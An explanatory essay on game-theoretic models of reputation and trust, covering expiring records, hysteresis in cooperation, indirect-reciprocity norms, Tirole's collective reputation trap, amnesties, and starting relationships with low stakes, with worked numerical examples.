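A community with more honest members can clear stigmas more often and still sustain full cooperation. If π is the share of honest members, the chance of clearing a stigma can be at most (2π − 1)/(bπ), which is 11 per cent for π = 0.6 and 25 per cent for π = 0.8. But the model leaves out most reasons to forgive. No player receives a stigma by mistake, and each has only one later match, so clearing a stigma cancels the whole punishment.

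### When to let a record expire

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, argue for erasing records, using a model of a market in which sellers' quality changes by chance. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth and leave an accurate review. Suppose a good product is worth 2, a bad one is worth nothing, every product costs the seller 1, and 40 per cent of sellers are good at any time. Buyers will then pay enough to cover the seller's cost only if the seller has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good.

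Permanent records eventually destroy this market, because every seller has a bad spell sooner or later and a bad review shuts a seller out for good. After the review, the chance that the seller is good starts at zero and rises towards 0.4 as the review becomes out of date, which is still below the 0.5 that buyers require. Nobody buys from the seller again, so no new evidence can show an improvement.

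Deleting old bad reviews can keep the market open. Buyers then cannot tell a seller whose bad review was deleted from other sellers without a record, so they pay a price based on the group's average quality. Each sale also produces a new review that helps later buyers. Suppose a seller's quality is redrawn about once every ten months and the seller has about one chance to sell each month. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formula for the best policy then implies deleting a bad review after about seven months, when the chance that the seller is good has risen to 0.20. A sale at that point loses 0.6 on average, but the information from the new review is worth the loss. If bad reviews were deleted within half a month, too many bad sellers would return and trade would collapse again.

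Good reviews should disappear sooner than bad ones, or not appear at all. If good reviews last, good sellers no longer belong to the group of sellers without records. The average quality of that group falls, and buyers stop trying unknown sellers.

One objection to erasing records is that it encourages fraud. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model leaves out this effect because its sellers do not choose their quality. They report that their results still hold when sellers can improve quality through effort, but under a narrower range of conditions. They also note that Elul and Gottardi reached the opposite advice in a model of borrowers' reputations and effort, which was to forget defaults and keep successful repayments on file for ever. Both pairs would eventually erase bad records, but they disagree about whether good records should be kept longer.

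How much an expiry date weakens deterrence depends on how much a player can gain from one breach. If a bad review shuts a seller out for seven months and the monthly discount factor δ is 0.9, the seller loses 4.7 months' profit in present value, compared with 9 under permanent exclusion. At δ = 0.99, the figures are 6.7 and 99. A seven-month record can therefore stop a patient seller from skimping on an order, but not from committing a fraud worth a year's profit, so records of serious deliberate breaches should last longer than records of occasional poor work.

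Errors strengthen the case for letting marks expire. If 2 per cent of good acts produce a false mark, about half of all players who have never defected will have at least one after 35 periods, and a permanent record becomes less and less useful for identifying honest players. Forgiveness can also help when the record depends on what players choose to disclose. Pei cites Ali and Miller's finding that forgiving past offenders can sustain more cooperation than permanently excluding them, because players have reasons to conceal past breaches.

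The effect of erasure also depends on who controls it. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market deletes bad reviews on a fixed schedule, after the seller has lost several months of trade because of them. In Pei's models, the offender can delete the evidence before the next partner sees it, and so may lose no trade.

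## How feedback between trust and cooperation creates tipping points

Clearing a bad record does little for two partners who have already stopped cooperating, because neither is doing anything that could earn the other's trust. Low trust leads them to defect, which keeps trust low. A very simple model is enough to show how this feedback can make the harm from a single breach permanent.

### The smallest model with a permanent loss

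In a simple model, two players have the same level of trust, T, which is the probability each assigns to the other being willing to cooperate until someone defects. Both cooperate if T is at least 0.5 and defect otherwise. Each period of cooperation closes a tenth of the gap between T and 1, and each period of defection removes a tenth of T. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman use the same updating rule, but their trust-builder chooses its actions, whereas here trust determines them.

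Pant and Yu's model has a tipping point at a trust level (T) of 0.5. The model is bistable, because trust approaches 1 from any level at or above 0.5 and zero from any level below it. In the worked example, a violation cuts trust from 0.80 to 0.57. Both players still cooperate in the next period, so trust rises, and it passes 0.80 again after eight periods. If the violation cut trust to 0.45 instead, both players would stop cooperating, and trust would fall to 0.27 after five periods and 0.16 after ten.

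The threshold follows from prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor δ of 0.6. The table gives a player's total discounted payoff for two plans against two kinds of partner.

| | Partner cooperates until someone defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until someone defects | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Cooperating gains 1 against the first kind of partner and loses 1 against the second, so it is worthwhile if the first kind is at least as likely as the second. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the general form of this calculation, which experimental economists use to predict when people will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. They found high cooperation only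 where cooperating was worthwhile even for players with serious doubts about their partner, which is a stricter condition than cooperation being an equilibrium.

This is hysteresis, because cooperation does not return after trust falls to 0.45, even though the violation is over and the payoffs are unchanged. The test that assumes perfect behaviour forever would not detect it, because the partner's trust would climb back above 0.5 if the violator cooperated unconditionally. The loss is permanent because the violator also distrusts the partner and so has no reason to cooperate.

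A farsighted player might cooperate first to restart the relationship. The player loses 1 for each unreturned act and gains 2 per period once cooperation is restored. At δ = 0.6, this is worthwhile only if the partner starts to cooperate after at most two unreturned acts. Two acts can raise the partner's trust from about 0.38 to 0.5, so foresight lowers the tipping point but does not remove it. The player would also need to be confident that the partner will respond, which is difficult when trust is low.

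An outsider could instead pay both players to cooperate for a while. One period of payment is enough at T = 0.45. Five are needed after ten periods of defection, and never more than seven. In this model, temporary payments can therefore restore cooperation that would otherwise be lost permanently, and they cost less if they start early.

### Raising and lowering the temptation

Hysteresis can also follow a gradual change in payoffs. Let the temptation, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, vary from its usual value of 5. The trust that a player needs in order to cooperate is then

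1 / (7 − temptation).

In a prisoner's dilemma the temptation must be above 3, so cooperation always requires trust above 0.25. If trust has fallen to zero, no reduction in temptation can restore cooperation. A more realistic assumption is that even long-standing opponents see some chance of cooperation, so defection moves trust towards 0.30 instead of zero. The table shows what happens if trust starts high and the temptation rises and then falls, slowly enough for trust to settle at each step.

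| Temptation | Trust needed | Outcome as temptation rises | Outcome as temptation falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.29 | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| 4.0 | 0.33 | Cooperation | Defection |
| 5.0 | 0.50 | Cooperation | Defection |
| 5.9 | 0.91 | Cooperation | Defection |
| 6.1 | Above 1 | Defection | Defection |

Cooperation collapses when the temptation rises above 6, because beyond that point even complete trust would not make cooperating worthwhile. It returns only when the temptation has fallen to about 3.67, so a graph of cooperation against temptation shows a hysteresis loop. For example, a rise from 5 to 5.9 and back has no lasting effect, but after a rise to 6.1, cooperation is still absent when the temptation returns to 5.

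Because of this loop, a temporary incentive can also have a permanent benefit. If the temptation falls to 3.5, the players cooperate again, and after four periods trust is above 0.5. The temptation can then return to 5 without ending cooperation. Brandts and Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory game where subjects earned more if they all made a high effort. Higher rewards for coordination improved it, and later cuts in those rewards had little effect. Large increases worked no better than small ones, as one would expect if an increase only has to move the group past a threshold.

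Communication can also move players from one stable outcome to another, though it cannot make an outcome stable. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) studied a repeated dilemma in which fewer than 1 per cent of subjects' continuing choices were cooperative. When subjects could exchange messages before the game, the figure was 80 per cent. Messages did not produce successful cooperation when a different discount factor made cooperation only barely an equilibrium.

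Cooperation requires more trust in larger groups. If cooperation pays only when every partner cooperates, and the gains and losses are the same as before, a player with two partners needs a trust of 0.71 in each, because the chance that both cooperate is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. Vespa and colleagues varied both group size and payoffs, and the success of cooperation changed as this kind of calculation predicted.

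### Reputations in pairs

A community can also get stuck at low cooperation after many members lose their good reputations. Indirect reciprocity means helping people in good standing, partly to stay in good standing and receive help from others later. In the usual model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and one member, the donor, can give up some payoff to provide the recipient with a larger benefit. Each person has a public reputation, either good or bad. A social norm specifies whom donors should help and how observers should judge donors.

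The simplest norm, image scoring, approves of helping and disapproves of refusing. Like the records that count defections, it penalises people who refuse to help a cheat. Better norms take the recipient's reputation into account, and sometimes the donor's. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe what the best-known group, the "leading eight", have in common:

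- Good donors help good recipients and keep their standing.
- Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse to help a bad recipient without penalty.
- A bad donor can regain good standing by helping a good recipient.

Glynatsi and colleagues also prove that pairwise reputations have no tipping point. Let h be the share of people in good standing. A donor's new reputation depends on two current reputations, the donor's and the recipient's, so the rate of change of h is a quadratic function of h. Observers sometimes make mistakes, so a few people gain good standing even when h is 0, and a few lose it even when h is 1. The rate of change is therefore positive at 0 and negative at 1, and because it is quadratic, it crosses zero exactly once in between. h settles at that level from any starting point. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation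 patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) uses the same result for players who also make mistakes in their actions.

Under a norm called Judging, a community can recover even when very few people are in good standing. A bad donor can regain good standing only by helping a good recipient. If 1 per cent of the population is good, a bad donor has only a 1 in 100 chance of meeting such a recipient. But if everyone acts as a donor once per round, each good person gives about one bad person the chance to recover, and usually keeps their own good standing. The number of good people therefore roughly doubles each round. After a wave of breaches, the community recovers without outside help, slowly at worst, provided that everyone follows the norm and sees the same reputations.

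### Reputations in groups of three

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, found that this changes when people interact in larger groups. In their main model, three random members of a large population each contribute 1 or nothing to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 3 and shared equally. Each player knows their own reputation and how many of the other two have a good one.

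A strategy specifies an action in each of these six situations, and a norm specifies how observers judge either action in each, which makes 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues checked all of them for evolutionary stability, meaning that a few newcomers with any other strategy would earn less than the residents. With a factor of 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 cooperative combinations were stable. At 1.1, where contributing brings much less benefit, only 128 remained, and these kept payoffs above 90 per cent of the maximum.

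These 128 combinations follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Every player contributes if both of the others are good, and a good player does not contribute if exactly one of them is bad. The principle is necessary only for cooperation that stays high despite errors and survives when the benefits are small. Wei and colleagues describe it as necessary for cooperation, but the other 528 combinations were stable without it at a factor of 2.

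Under 12 of the 128 norms, reputations have two stable levels, one where most people are good and one where almost everyone is bad and contributes nothing. All 12 make it hard for bad players to recover when good players are scarce. If both of the others in the group are bad, a bad player stays bad whatever they do. If one is good and one is bad, a bad player who withholds the contribution stays bad. Under the strictest norms, contributing in such a mixed group doesn't help either, so a bad player can recover only when both of the others are good.

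An example with one of these strict norms shows where the tipping point comes from. It uses Wei and colleagues' assumption that observers wrongly give a bad mark 5 per cent of the time and a good one 0.01 per cent of the time. It also assumes that players never fail to contribute by accident, and that good players who withhold contributions from two bad ones keep their standing. When the share of good players, h, is small, they lose their standing through wrongful marks at a rate of 0.05 × h. Bad players recover at a rate of about 0.95 × h², because they must meet two good players at once. These rates balance when h is about 0.05. Solving the full equation puts the tipping point at 5.4 per cent, between stable levels of 0.2 and 94 per cent. When players interact in pairs, recovery is proportional to h, so it can exceed the losses however few good players remain.

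The example also shows irreversible hysteresis. As players more often fail to make contributions they intended, the cooperative level survives until the failure rate reaches about 54 per cent. Once it has collapsed, reducing the failure rate to zero does not restore it.

Several other changes would help a collapsed community recover. An amnesty that restores good standing to a tenth of the population would carry it past the tipping point, and the rest would then recover through their own conduct. A different norm, under which bad players can also recover by contributing in mixed groups, would remove the bad state. So would cutting wrongful bad marks from 5 to 1 per cent, or raising wrongful good marks from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Wrongful good marks make cheats harder to identify in a cooperative community, but they help a collapsed one recover. In the case Wei and colleagues examined most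 closely, there was no second stable level as long as wrongful bad marks were at most 20 times as common as wrongful good ones.

The result for pairs is a theorem that covers every norm of its kind. The result for groups of three depends on the norm and the error rates, and 116 of the 128 combinations showed no bistability. Wei and colleagues found the same kind of trap in groups of four under norms that block recovery in similar ways. Their equations assume an infinite population with public reputations, so they do not show how often real communities face such a trap.

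### Learners and networks

Simulations show that tipping points can also arise when players learn from experience and interact only with neighbours. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + b for defecting on a cooperator, and −b for cooperating with a defector. An agent's reputation rose when it cooperated and fell when it defected. Agents learned by trial and error which action brought a higher reward. The reward combined an agent's own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff, which had more weight when the neighbours had good reputations.

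The populations could reach full cooperation when b was 0.42 or less, and they ended in full defection when it was much higher. At intermediate values such as 0.47, runs that differed only in their random starts ended with either about 80 per cent cooperation or none. Cooperation prevailed if some clusters of cooperators survived an early wave of defection and grew. In the runs that ended with no cooperation, agents rarely had cooperative neighbours, so they never learned how high the payoff from mutual cooperation was.

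Zhao and colleagues also derived an approximate threshold for cooperation. An agent does better by cooperating if its neighbours' average reputation is above 4b/(1 + 5b). If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, an agent needs two cooperative neighbours out of four at b = 0.30, and three at b = 0.45. A temporary intervention is therefore more likely to work if it creates a compact cluster of cooperators than if it scatters the same number across the grid.

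This is weaker evidence for hysteresis than for bistability. Zhao and colleagues calculated a hysteresis loop with their approximation, but their simulations used different starting points and did not raise and lower b in a continuous run. The result also depends on the unusual assumption that agents care more about their neighbours' payoffs when those neighbours have good reputations.

In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) gradually raised and lowered the temptation to defect. Their 120,000 simulated players had no reputations and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, cooperation always followed the same path up and down. On random networks with varying numbers of neighbours, cooperation also retraced its path if the change in temptation was reversed early. But once cooperation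 had come within about 0.2 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, every one of the 1,000 networks showed hysteresis, meaning that cooperation returned along a different path. After a near-total collapse, the few remaining cooperators formed a cluster too small to grow until the temptation fell well below the level at which cooperation had first declined.

On networks with a few very highly connected players, only about 5 per cent of runs showed strong hysteresis. When Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues kept both strategies from dying out, they could push cooperation closer to its limits, and all the networks they tested then showed hysteresis. A study that changes conditions only moderately can therefore find that a system is completely reversible, even if a larger shock would do much longer-lasting damage. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) also found hysteresis in a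 simulated public goods game with punishment, after slowly raising and then lowering the benefit from contributions.

A tipping point can arise without distrust or bad records. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026), payoffs depend only on how many people currently cooperate. For some payoffs, the population ends in full cooperation if more than half of its members cooperate at the start, and in full defection if fewer do. Clearing records would not change the outcome in this case, but a temporary intervention that raised cooperation above half would lead to full cooperation.

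Chance can also restore trust after a seemingly permanent loss, especially in small groups. In *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies*, da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet (2014) simulated networks in which trust helps members form links, and links to trusted members raise trust. Under the same conditions, a network that started with many links could stay well connected while one that started with none stayed sparse. Networks of up to about 100 members sometimes switched between the two states without an outside shock. The probability of a switch fell exponentially with network size, so a large network could remain in the low-trust state for longer than anyone could observe.

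## How one group's past violations bind its new members

Someone who knows little about a particular customs officer or builder will judge that person partly by how others in the same group have behaved. People may therefore distrust new members for breaches they had no part in. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, showed that newcomers who inherit this distrust may have good reason to cheat too, so the distrust can persist even after everyone who caused it has left.

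### Agents, partners and records

In each period, every agent in the group meets a new partner, who offers either a valuable task or a safe one. The partner gains more from the valuable task if the agent is honest and loses more if the agent cheats, just as the furniture maker had more to gain or lose with fine-grade timber than with planks. Honest agents never cheat, dishonest agents always do, and opportunists choose whichever benefits them more. An agent earns B from the valuable task and b from the safe one, and cheating adds G to either payoff.

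Some agents leave after each period, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them. If an agent has ever cheated, the partner finds out with probability x and otherwise sees a clean record. The partner can't see how long the agent has been in the group, so a clean record may belong to a newcomer, an honest veteran or a cheat who wasn't found out. Trust in this model is the probability that an agent with a clean record will behave honestly in the current period.

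In the general version, x rises with each further violation, but by less each time. To study shocks, Tirole holds x constant after the first violation, so an opportunist who has cheated once loses nothing more by cheating again.

Suppose 40 per cent of agents are honest, 10 per cent are dishonest and 50 per cent are opportunists. Nine in ten agents stay from one period to the next, and x is 0.5. The valuable task is worth 1 more to an agent than the safe one, and cheating adds 0.4. Agents multiply next period's payoff by 0.95 for impatience and by 0.9 for the chance of leaving, so δ is 0.855. Partners offer the valuable task if trust is at least 0.8.

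### Low and high corruption

If opportunists are honest, the only cheats are the dishonest agents. A tenth of these are new and have no past to expose, and half of the rest escape detection, so 55 per cent have a clean record. Trust is therefore

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.55) = 0.94,

and partners offer the valuable task to everyone with a clean record. An opportunist who started cheating would gain 0.4 in every period, which is worth 2.76 in total. From the next period on, they would also lose the valuable task half the time, at a total cost of 2.95. Honesty pays, but only just.

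If opportunists all cheat, trust is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55) = 0.55.

Partners then offer everyone the safe task, so a clean record gains opportunists nothing and they do best by cheating. With these payoffs, both outcomes are equilibria for any x between about 0.47 and 0.93. If x is lower, exposure is too rare to deter anyone. If x is higher, partners trust a clean record even in a corrupt group, which gives opportunists a reason to keep one.

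### One bad period

Suppose the group starts with low corruption, and for a single period the gain from cheating is so large that every opportunist cheats. Payoffs return to normal the next period, but the opportunists who cheated keep cheating because their past may be exposed whatever they do now. They leave the group gradually, and after t periods they make up a fraction 0.9ᵗ of all opportunists.

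The best case for the group is that every newcomer who is not dishonest behaves honestly. Trust after t periods would then be

(0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ) / (0.955 − 0.25 × 0.9ᵗ).

| Periods since the shock | Opportunists who took part | Trust if opportunist newcomers are honest | Trust if they cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
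| 8 | 43% | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Even in this best case, partners would distrust clean records for seven periods. An opportunist who arrives in period 1 would get the safe task throughout, with or without a clean record. They would gain 1.84 by cheating in those periods and lose at most 1.15 afterwards from missed offers of the valuable task. The newcomer therefore does better by cheating, whatever other newcomers do.

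Opportunists who arrive in period 2 find that every opportunist before them has cheated. They face at least seven periods of suspicion, so they cheat too, and every later generation does the same for the same reason. After 50 periods, fewer than 1 in 100 opportunists were present for the shock, but trust is still 0.55. Cooperation never recovers even though payoffs returned to normal after one period, an effect called hysteresis.

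This test is stricter than necessary because it ignores what a cheat gains after suspicion ends. The published version, Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a group to rebuild its reputation. In this example, counting the later gains as well shows that newcomers cheat if

G > x × δᵀ × (B − b),

where T is the number of periods for which partners would distrust them even in the best case. The right-hand side is 0.43 for one period of suspicion and 0.37 for two. Since G is 0.4, two periods are enough to create the trap.

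If a smaller shock tempts only some of the opportunists, its effects might not last that long. The group can return to low corruption, but only if fewer than about 56 per cent of the opportunists cheat and partners and opportunists expect each other to behave well.

### Why a short clean-up fails

If the government of the corrupt society runs a campaign that makes cheating unprofitable for one period, newcomers stay honest during it. But the older cheats are still in the group, and suspicion would last at least another six periods. Over those six periods an opportunist gains 1.68 from cheating, while the later loss is at most 1.35. Opportunists, including those who arrived during the campaign, therefore cheat as soon as it ends, and the campaign has no lasting effect.

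By the exact test, a campaign in this example must last at least six periods before honesty can be the better choice again, although a single bad period was enough to ruin the group's reputation. Even after six periods without cheating, recovery isn't guaranteed, because opportunists who expect continued distrust will still cheat.

Tirole calls this asymmetry an example and says there is no general result that corruption rises faster than it falls. The model also doesn't imply that corrupt societies stay corrupt whatever happens. Tirole points out that corruption was pervasive in England two centuries ago and has since declined greatly.

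### Changing the assumptions

The trap depends on partners not knowing when an agent arrived. If they knew, they would not suspect newcomers of taking part in the shock. A newcomer could start with trust of 0.90, the combined share of honest agents and opportunists, and would then have reason to stay honest. Partners would still distrust the older generation, including its honest members, but about half of that generation would be gone after seven periods.

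Forgetting can also remove the trap. Suppose partners can discover only what an agent did in the previous period, again with probability 0.5. An opportunist who took part in the shock can then clear their record with one honest period. An opportunist who cheats again gains 0.4 but loses an expected 0.43 in the next period, so the whole group can return to honesty immediately. Tirole expected that forgetting would allow individuals to resume honest behaviour, but did not model it. Making exposure permanent, so that a caught cheat has a public record for life, did not change the main results.

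Better records shorten the suspicion because they help partners tell newcomers from old cheats. If x is 0.7 instead of 0.5, suspicion after the shock lasts three periods in the best case, and newcomers are better off staying honest. The trap disappears when x reaches about 0.68.

Better records can do harm, however, where officials extort bribes for services they owe. In Tirole's model, opportunistic officials want a reputation for never helping without a bribe, because a firm stops offering bribes to an official once it learns that the official has helped without one. Extortion can be an equilibrium only if firms are reasonably well informed about officials' pasts. Otherwise, an official who helped without a bribe would lose too little in future bribes to make holding out worthwhile.

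No rate of turnover frees this group from the trap, because faster turnover removes the old cheats sooner but also gives everyone less reason to protect a reputation. If only 85 per cent of agents stay each period, suspicion lasts four periods instead of seven, but newcomers still cheat. If fewer than 84 per cent stay, opportunists cheat even in a group that partners trust.

Replacing everyone at once, by contrast, removes the old cheats without shortening later careers. Tirole considers this for a firm whose customers see only the average quality of its past output. Workers share the revenue, and the firm fires anyone it catches doing poor work. Suppose a good item is worth $60 to a customer, a bad one is worth nothing, and careful work takes an opportunist effort worth $40. With the same shares of types and the same rates as before, the firm can charge about $59 an item if opportunists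 work carefully and $47 if they don't. Opportunists benefit from working carefully only if the price is above about $54, because otherwise the job isn't valuable enough for them to protect.

A period of lax management can therefore leave such a firm with a permanently bad reputation. Firing only the workers it catches cheating will not repair that reputation. Tirole concludes that the firm's only chance is to dismiss its whole workforce, including the honest workers, if it can afford to.

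### Amnesty

An amnesty that erases everyone's past violations has a similar effect without replacing anyone. Partners still know that most of the group cheated, but the opportunists now have clean records to protect. If partners expect the opportunists to be honest, trust is 0.90 and the opportunists do better by being honest. If partners expect them to go on cheating, trust is 0.40 and the corruption continues. An amnesty therefore makes recovery possible, but it succeeds only if partners' expectations change.

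People must also believe that the amnesty won't be repeated. If they expected a 7 per cent chance of another one in each period, the expected loss from cheating would fall below 0.4, and opportunists would cheat even in a group that partners trusted. Like clearing an individual's record, a group amnesty weakens deterrence, but a single unexpected one does so only if it leads people to expect more.

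MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Required Reading #6* (2008) includes a question on how an amnesty would work under two rival explanations of group reputation. If a group behaves badly because its members share some trait, erasing their records does not change the trait. The other explanation is a static model of statistical discrimination, where employers judge workers partly by their group. Low expectations discourage workers from acquiring skills, which makes those expectations accurate. That model has no past offences to erase, and changing expectations is enough to move the group to the better outcome.

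In Tirole's model, making everyone's past behaviour fully visible for one period does not free the group from its bad reputation if later partners are as poorly informed as before, because those partners will suspect newcomers again in the next period. If this information goes into a permanent public record, the old cheats can no longer pass as honest, and newcomers can earn trust.

Che, Chung and Qiao (2017) studied a related choice, whether to give former political leaders immunity from prosecution. With immunity, their model settles at a middling level of corruption. Without it, the model always has a worse outcome, in which corrupt leaders choose corrupt successors, and sometimes also a better one, in which clean leaders choose clean successors. Removing immunity therefore helps only if the better outcome exists and the country starts close enough to it.

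### Later models and tests

In Tirole's model, expectations can still decide the outcome when the trap does not hold. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, removed this ambiguity by letting the cost of good work change at random over time. Each worker has a good or bad record, and employers pay more when they expect more effort. How much a bad record lowers a worker's pay depends on the rest of the group. Levin compares this to a malpractice suit, after which a doctor loses many patients if they think only careless doctors are sued, but few if they think suits are common and uninformative.

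Whatever others do, no worker makes an effort if the cost of good work is high enough, and every productive worker does if it is low enough. Because the cost may drift to either extreme, these cases limit what workers can reasonably expect at the costs in between. Levin proves that, under further assumptions about pay and strategies, only one equilibrium remains. In it, productive workers make an effort when the cost is below a threshold, which is higher for groups with better reputations.

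A respected group therefore keeps working well at costs that would make a distrusted group give up. If rising costs ruin the group's reputation, good work may not resume until costs fall well below their old level, which is the same kind of hysteresis loop as in the temptation example. The loop arises here even though workers can repair a bad record, unlike opportunists in Tirole's model. But if costs drift without limit, they will eventually fall far enough for good work to resume, so even a very bad reputation ends, though possibly after a very long time.

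Kim and Loury (2018) combined the two views in a model of statistical discrimination that allows for change over time. They found that when a group's reputation falls within a certain low range, which they call a reputation trap, no change in expectations can help it escape. Outside that range, optimistic expectations can lead to a good reputation and pessimistic ones to a bad one. The 56 per cent limit in the example above separates the same two cases.

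Judging people by their group can sometimes encourage good behaviour. In Fleckinger's (2024) model, buyers judge a producer's goods by the group's reputation unless an inspection identifies the goods as high quality. The model has a single equilibrium, in which sharing a reputation leads the more efficient producers to make a greater effort. Total quality can then be higher than if each producer had only an individual reputation. However, such groups tend to break up without payments between members.

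Real cases of lasting corruption are weak evidence for inherited distrust, because other mechanisms would produce much the same pattern. Tirole mentions that corrupt officials may prefer corrupt subordinates, who share their bribes, and corrupt successors, who won't make them look bad. Corruption can also reduce tax revenue and so keep officials' pay low, which makes bribes more tempting.

A laboratory experiment can rule out these other explanations. *Sustaining Group Reputation* reports a trust game in which subjects could identify their partner only by group. The experimenters varied whether subjects learned how a group's members had behaved in earlier exchanges. When subjects had this information, good behaviour led to larger gains from later exchanges with that group, and bad behaviour led to smaller gains. This supports the first step in Tirole's argument, that partners hold a group's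 past against its current members, but not the further claim that the effect outlasts complete turnover. In some treatments, members could also punish others in their own group, and the threat alone discouraged bad behaviour.

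## Starting small and rebuilding after a breach

If nobody can see a violator's past, and the violator belongs to no group with a bad reputation, he or she can leave the injured partner and start again with a stranger. If strangers offered full cooperation at once, the violator would lose nothing by leaving, and the threat to end a relationship would deter no one. Starting every relationship with low stakes solves this problem, because a violator who leaves has to go through the low-stakes period again.

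### How a slow start deters cheating

Ghosh and Ray (2023) make this argument in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, which extends a model they published in 1996. In the model, strangers from a very large population meet in pairs, and nobody keeps records. Each period, a pair cooperates at some level, and then either player may leave and find a new partner immediately.

Let x be the stake, as a share of full cooperation, and suppose that gains and losses grow in proportion to it. With the usual payoffs, mutual defection pays 1, mutual cooperation pays 1 + 2x, and defecting on a cooperator pays 1 + 4x. Cheating therefore gains 2x today but sends the cheat back to the start of a new relationship. It does not pay if

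2x ≤ δ × (value of continuing − value of starting again).

If the stake were the same in every period, the two values would be equal and players would always gain by cheating. The stakes therefore have to rise. The table gives schedules of stakes that just satisfy the condition in every period, for two discount factors.

| Period of the relationship | Stake, δ = 0.9 | Stake, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
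| 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

At δ = 0.9, full cooperation from the first day would be worth 20 more than mutual defection. The slow start reduces this to 17.8. A player who cheats loses the difference of 2.2 one period later. Discounted to today, that loss is 2, exactly the gain from cheating at full stakes. Ghosh and Ray prove that no schedule that deters cheating can be worth more to new partners than this slow start.

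Partners can bear the same loss in other ways. In this example, the quickest route to full cooperation is to do nothing together in the first period, start at stakes of 0.88 in the second and go to full stakes in the third. Wasteful gifts between new partners would also work, such as the engagement rings and lavish business dinners that Ghosh and Ray mention. If new partners were hard to find, so that a cheat had at most a 44 per cent chance of meeting one each period, everyone could start at full stakes.

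The same condition applies when the offender restarts with the injured partner. An offender will not accept worse terms than a stranger would offer, and if the offender could expect better terms, the breach would have been profitable. The pair therefore goes back to a stake of 0.44 and reaches 0.90 again in the fourth period, or in the thirteenth if δ is 0.6. Cooperation recovers fully but slowly, even if the victim thinks no worse of the offender than before.

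### The temptation to skip the slow start

Two new partners who expect every other pair to start slowly would rather begin at full stakes. They could do so safely, because a player who cheated would have to start slowly with someone else. But if every pair skipped the slow start, a cheater would lose nothing by moving to a new partner. Punishments that both players would rather cancel have the same weakness.

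Ghosh and Ray's answer relies on players being unsure how patient their partners are. Suppose some of the people looking for partners are so impatient that they always defect, the rest are patient, with δ = 0.9, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart in advance. One period at any positive stake reveals which kind a partner is, because only a patient partner cooperates. Two patient players can then move straight to full stakes. Ghosh and Ray compare this to the small "testing loan" that some lenders give a new client.

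If half the pool is patient, the first stake is 0.86. The pair has no reason to raise it, because above that level even a patient player would rather defect than cooperate and face a 50% chance of being cheated. Starting small is now in the pair's own interest, and it also gives everyone a reason to stay with their partner.

Impatient players also deter cheating, since a cheat may meet several of them before finding another patient partner. If only 40 per cent of the pool is patient, this delay is enough of a deterrent, and patient players can open at full stakes. If less than a third is patient, any substantial first stake loses money on average, so patient players open with a token one. The arrangement fails once more than about 60 per cent are patient, because new pairs then want to open at stakes so high that starting again is no longer much of a punishment. Ghosh and Ray prove that there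 is always an upper limit on the share of patient players. Below it, the stakes that pairs choose for themselves are also the best ones for patient players as a whole.

The model is less clear about reconciliation. A partner who passed the first test and cheated later is still known to be patient, while a stranger may not be. If half the pool is patient, full cooperation with the offender is worth 20 to the victim, compared with 17.1 for starting again with a stranger. The victim is therefore tempted to forgive at once, which would remove the deterrent to cheating. Ghosh and Ray raise this problem but do not resolve it.

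### Learning what cooperation involves

Ghosh and Ray's players know what cooperation looks like, but *Building Routines* (Chassang 2008) studies partners who have to find out. A new plant manager, for example, can see which repair procedure the maintenance team uses but doesn't know which ones are useful. Useful procedures take effort and sometimes fail, while useless ones take no effort and never work. When an untried procedure fails, the manager cannot tell whether the team was unlucky or only pretended to work. To motivate the team to make the effort, the manager has to suspend cooperation after some of these failures, including some that were only bad luck.

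Once a procedure has worked, the manager knows it is useful. If it later fails, the manager can see that the team was right to try it and has no reason to punish them. The same failure can therefore interrupt a new relationship but leave an established one unharmed. Each known procedure also makes it riskier for the team to pretend to work. If each procedure is independently usable on one day in five, a team that does no real work is caught on 20 per cent of days when the manager knows one procedure, and on 49 per cent when the manager knows three.

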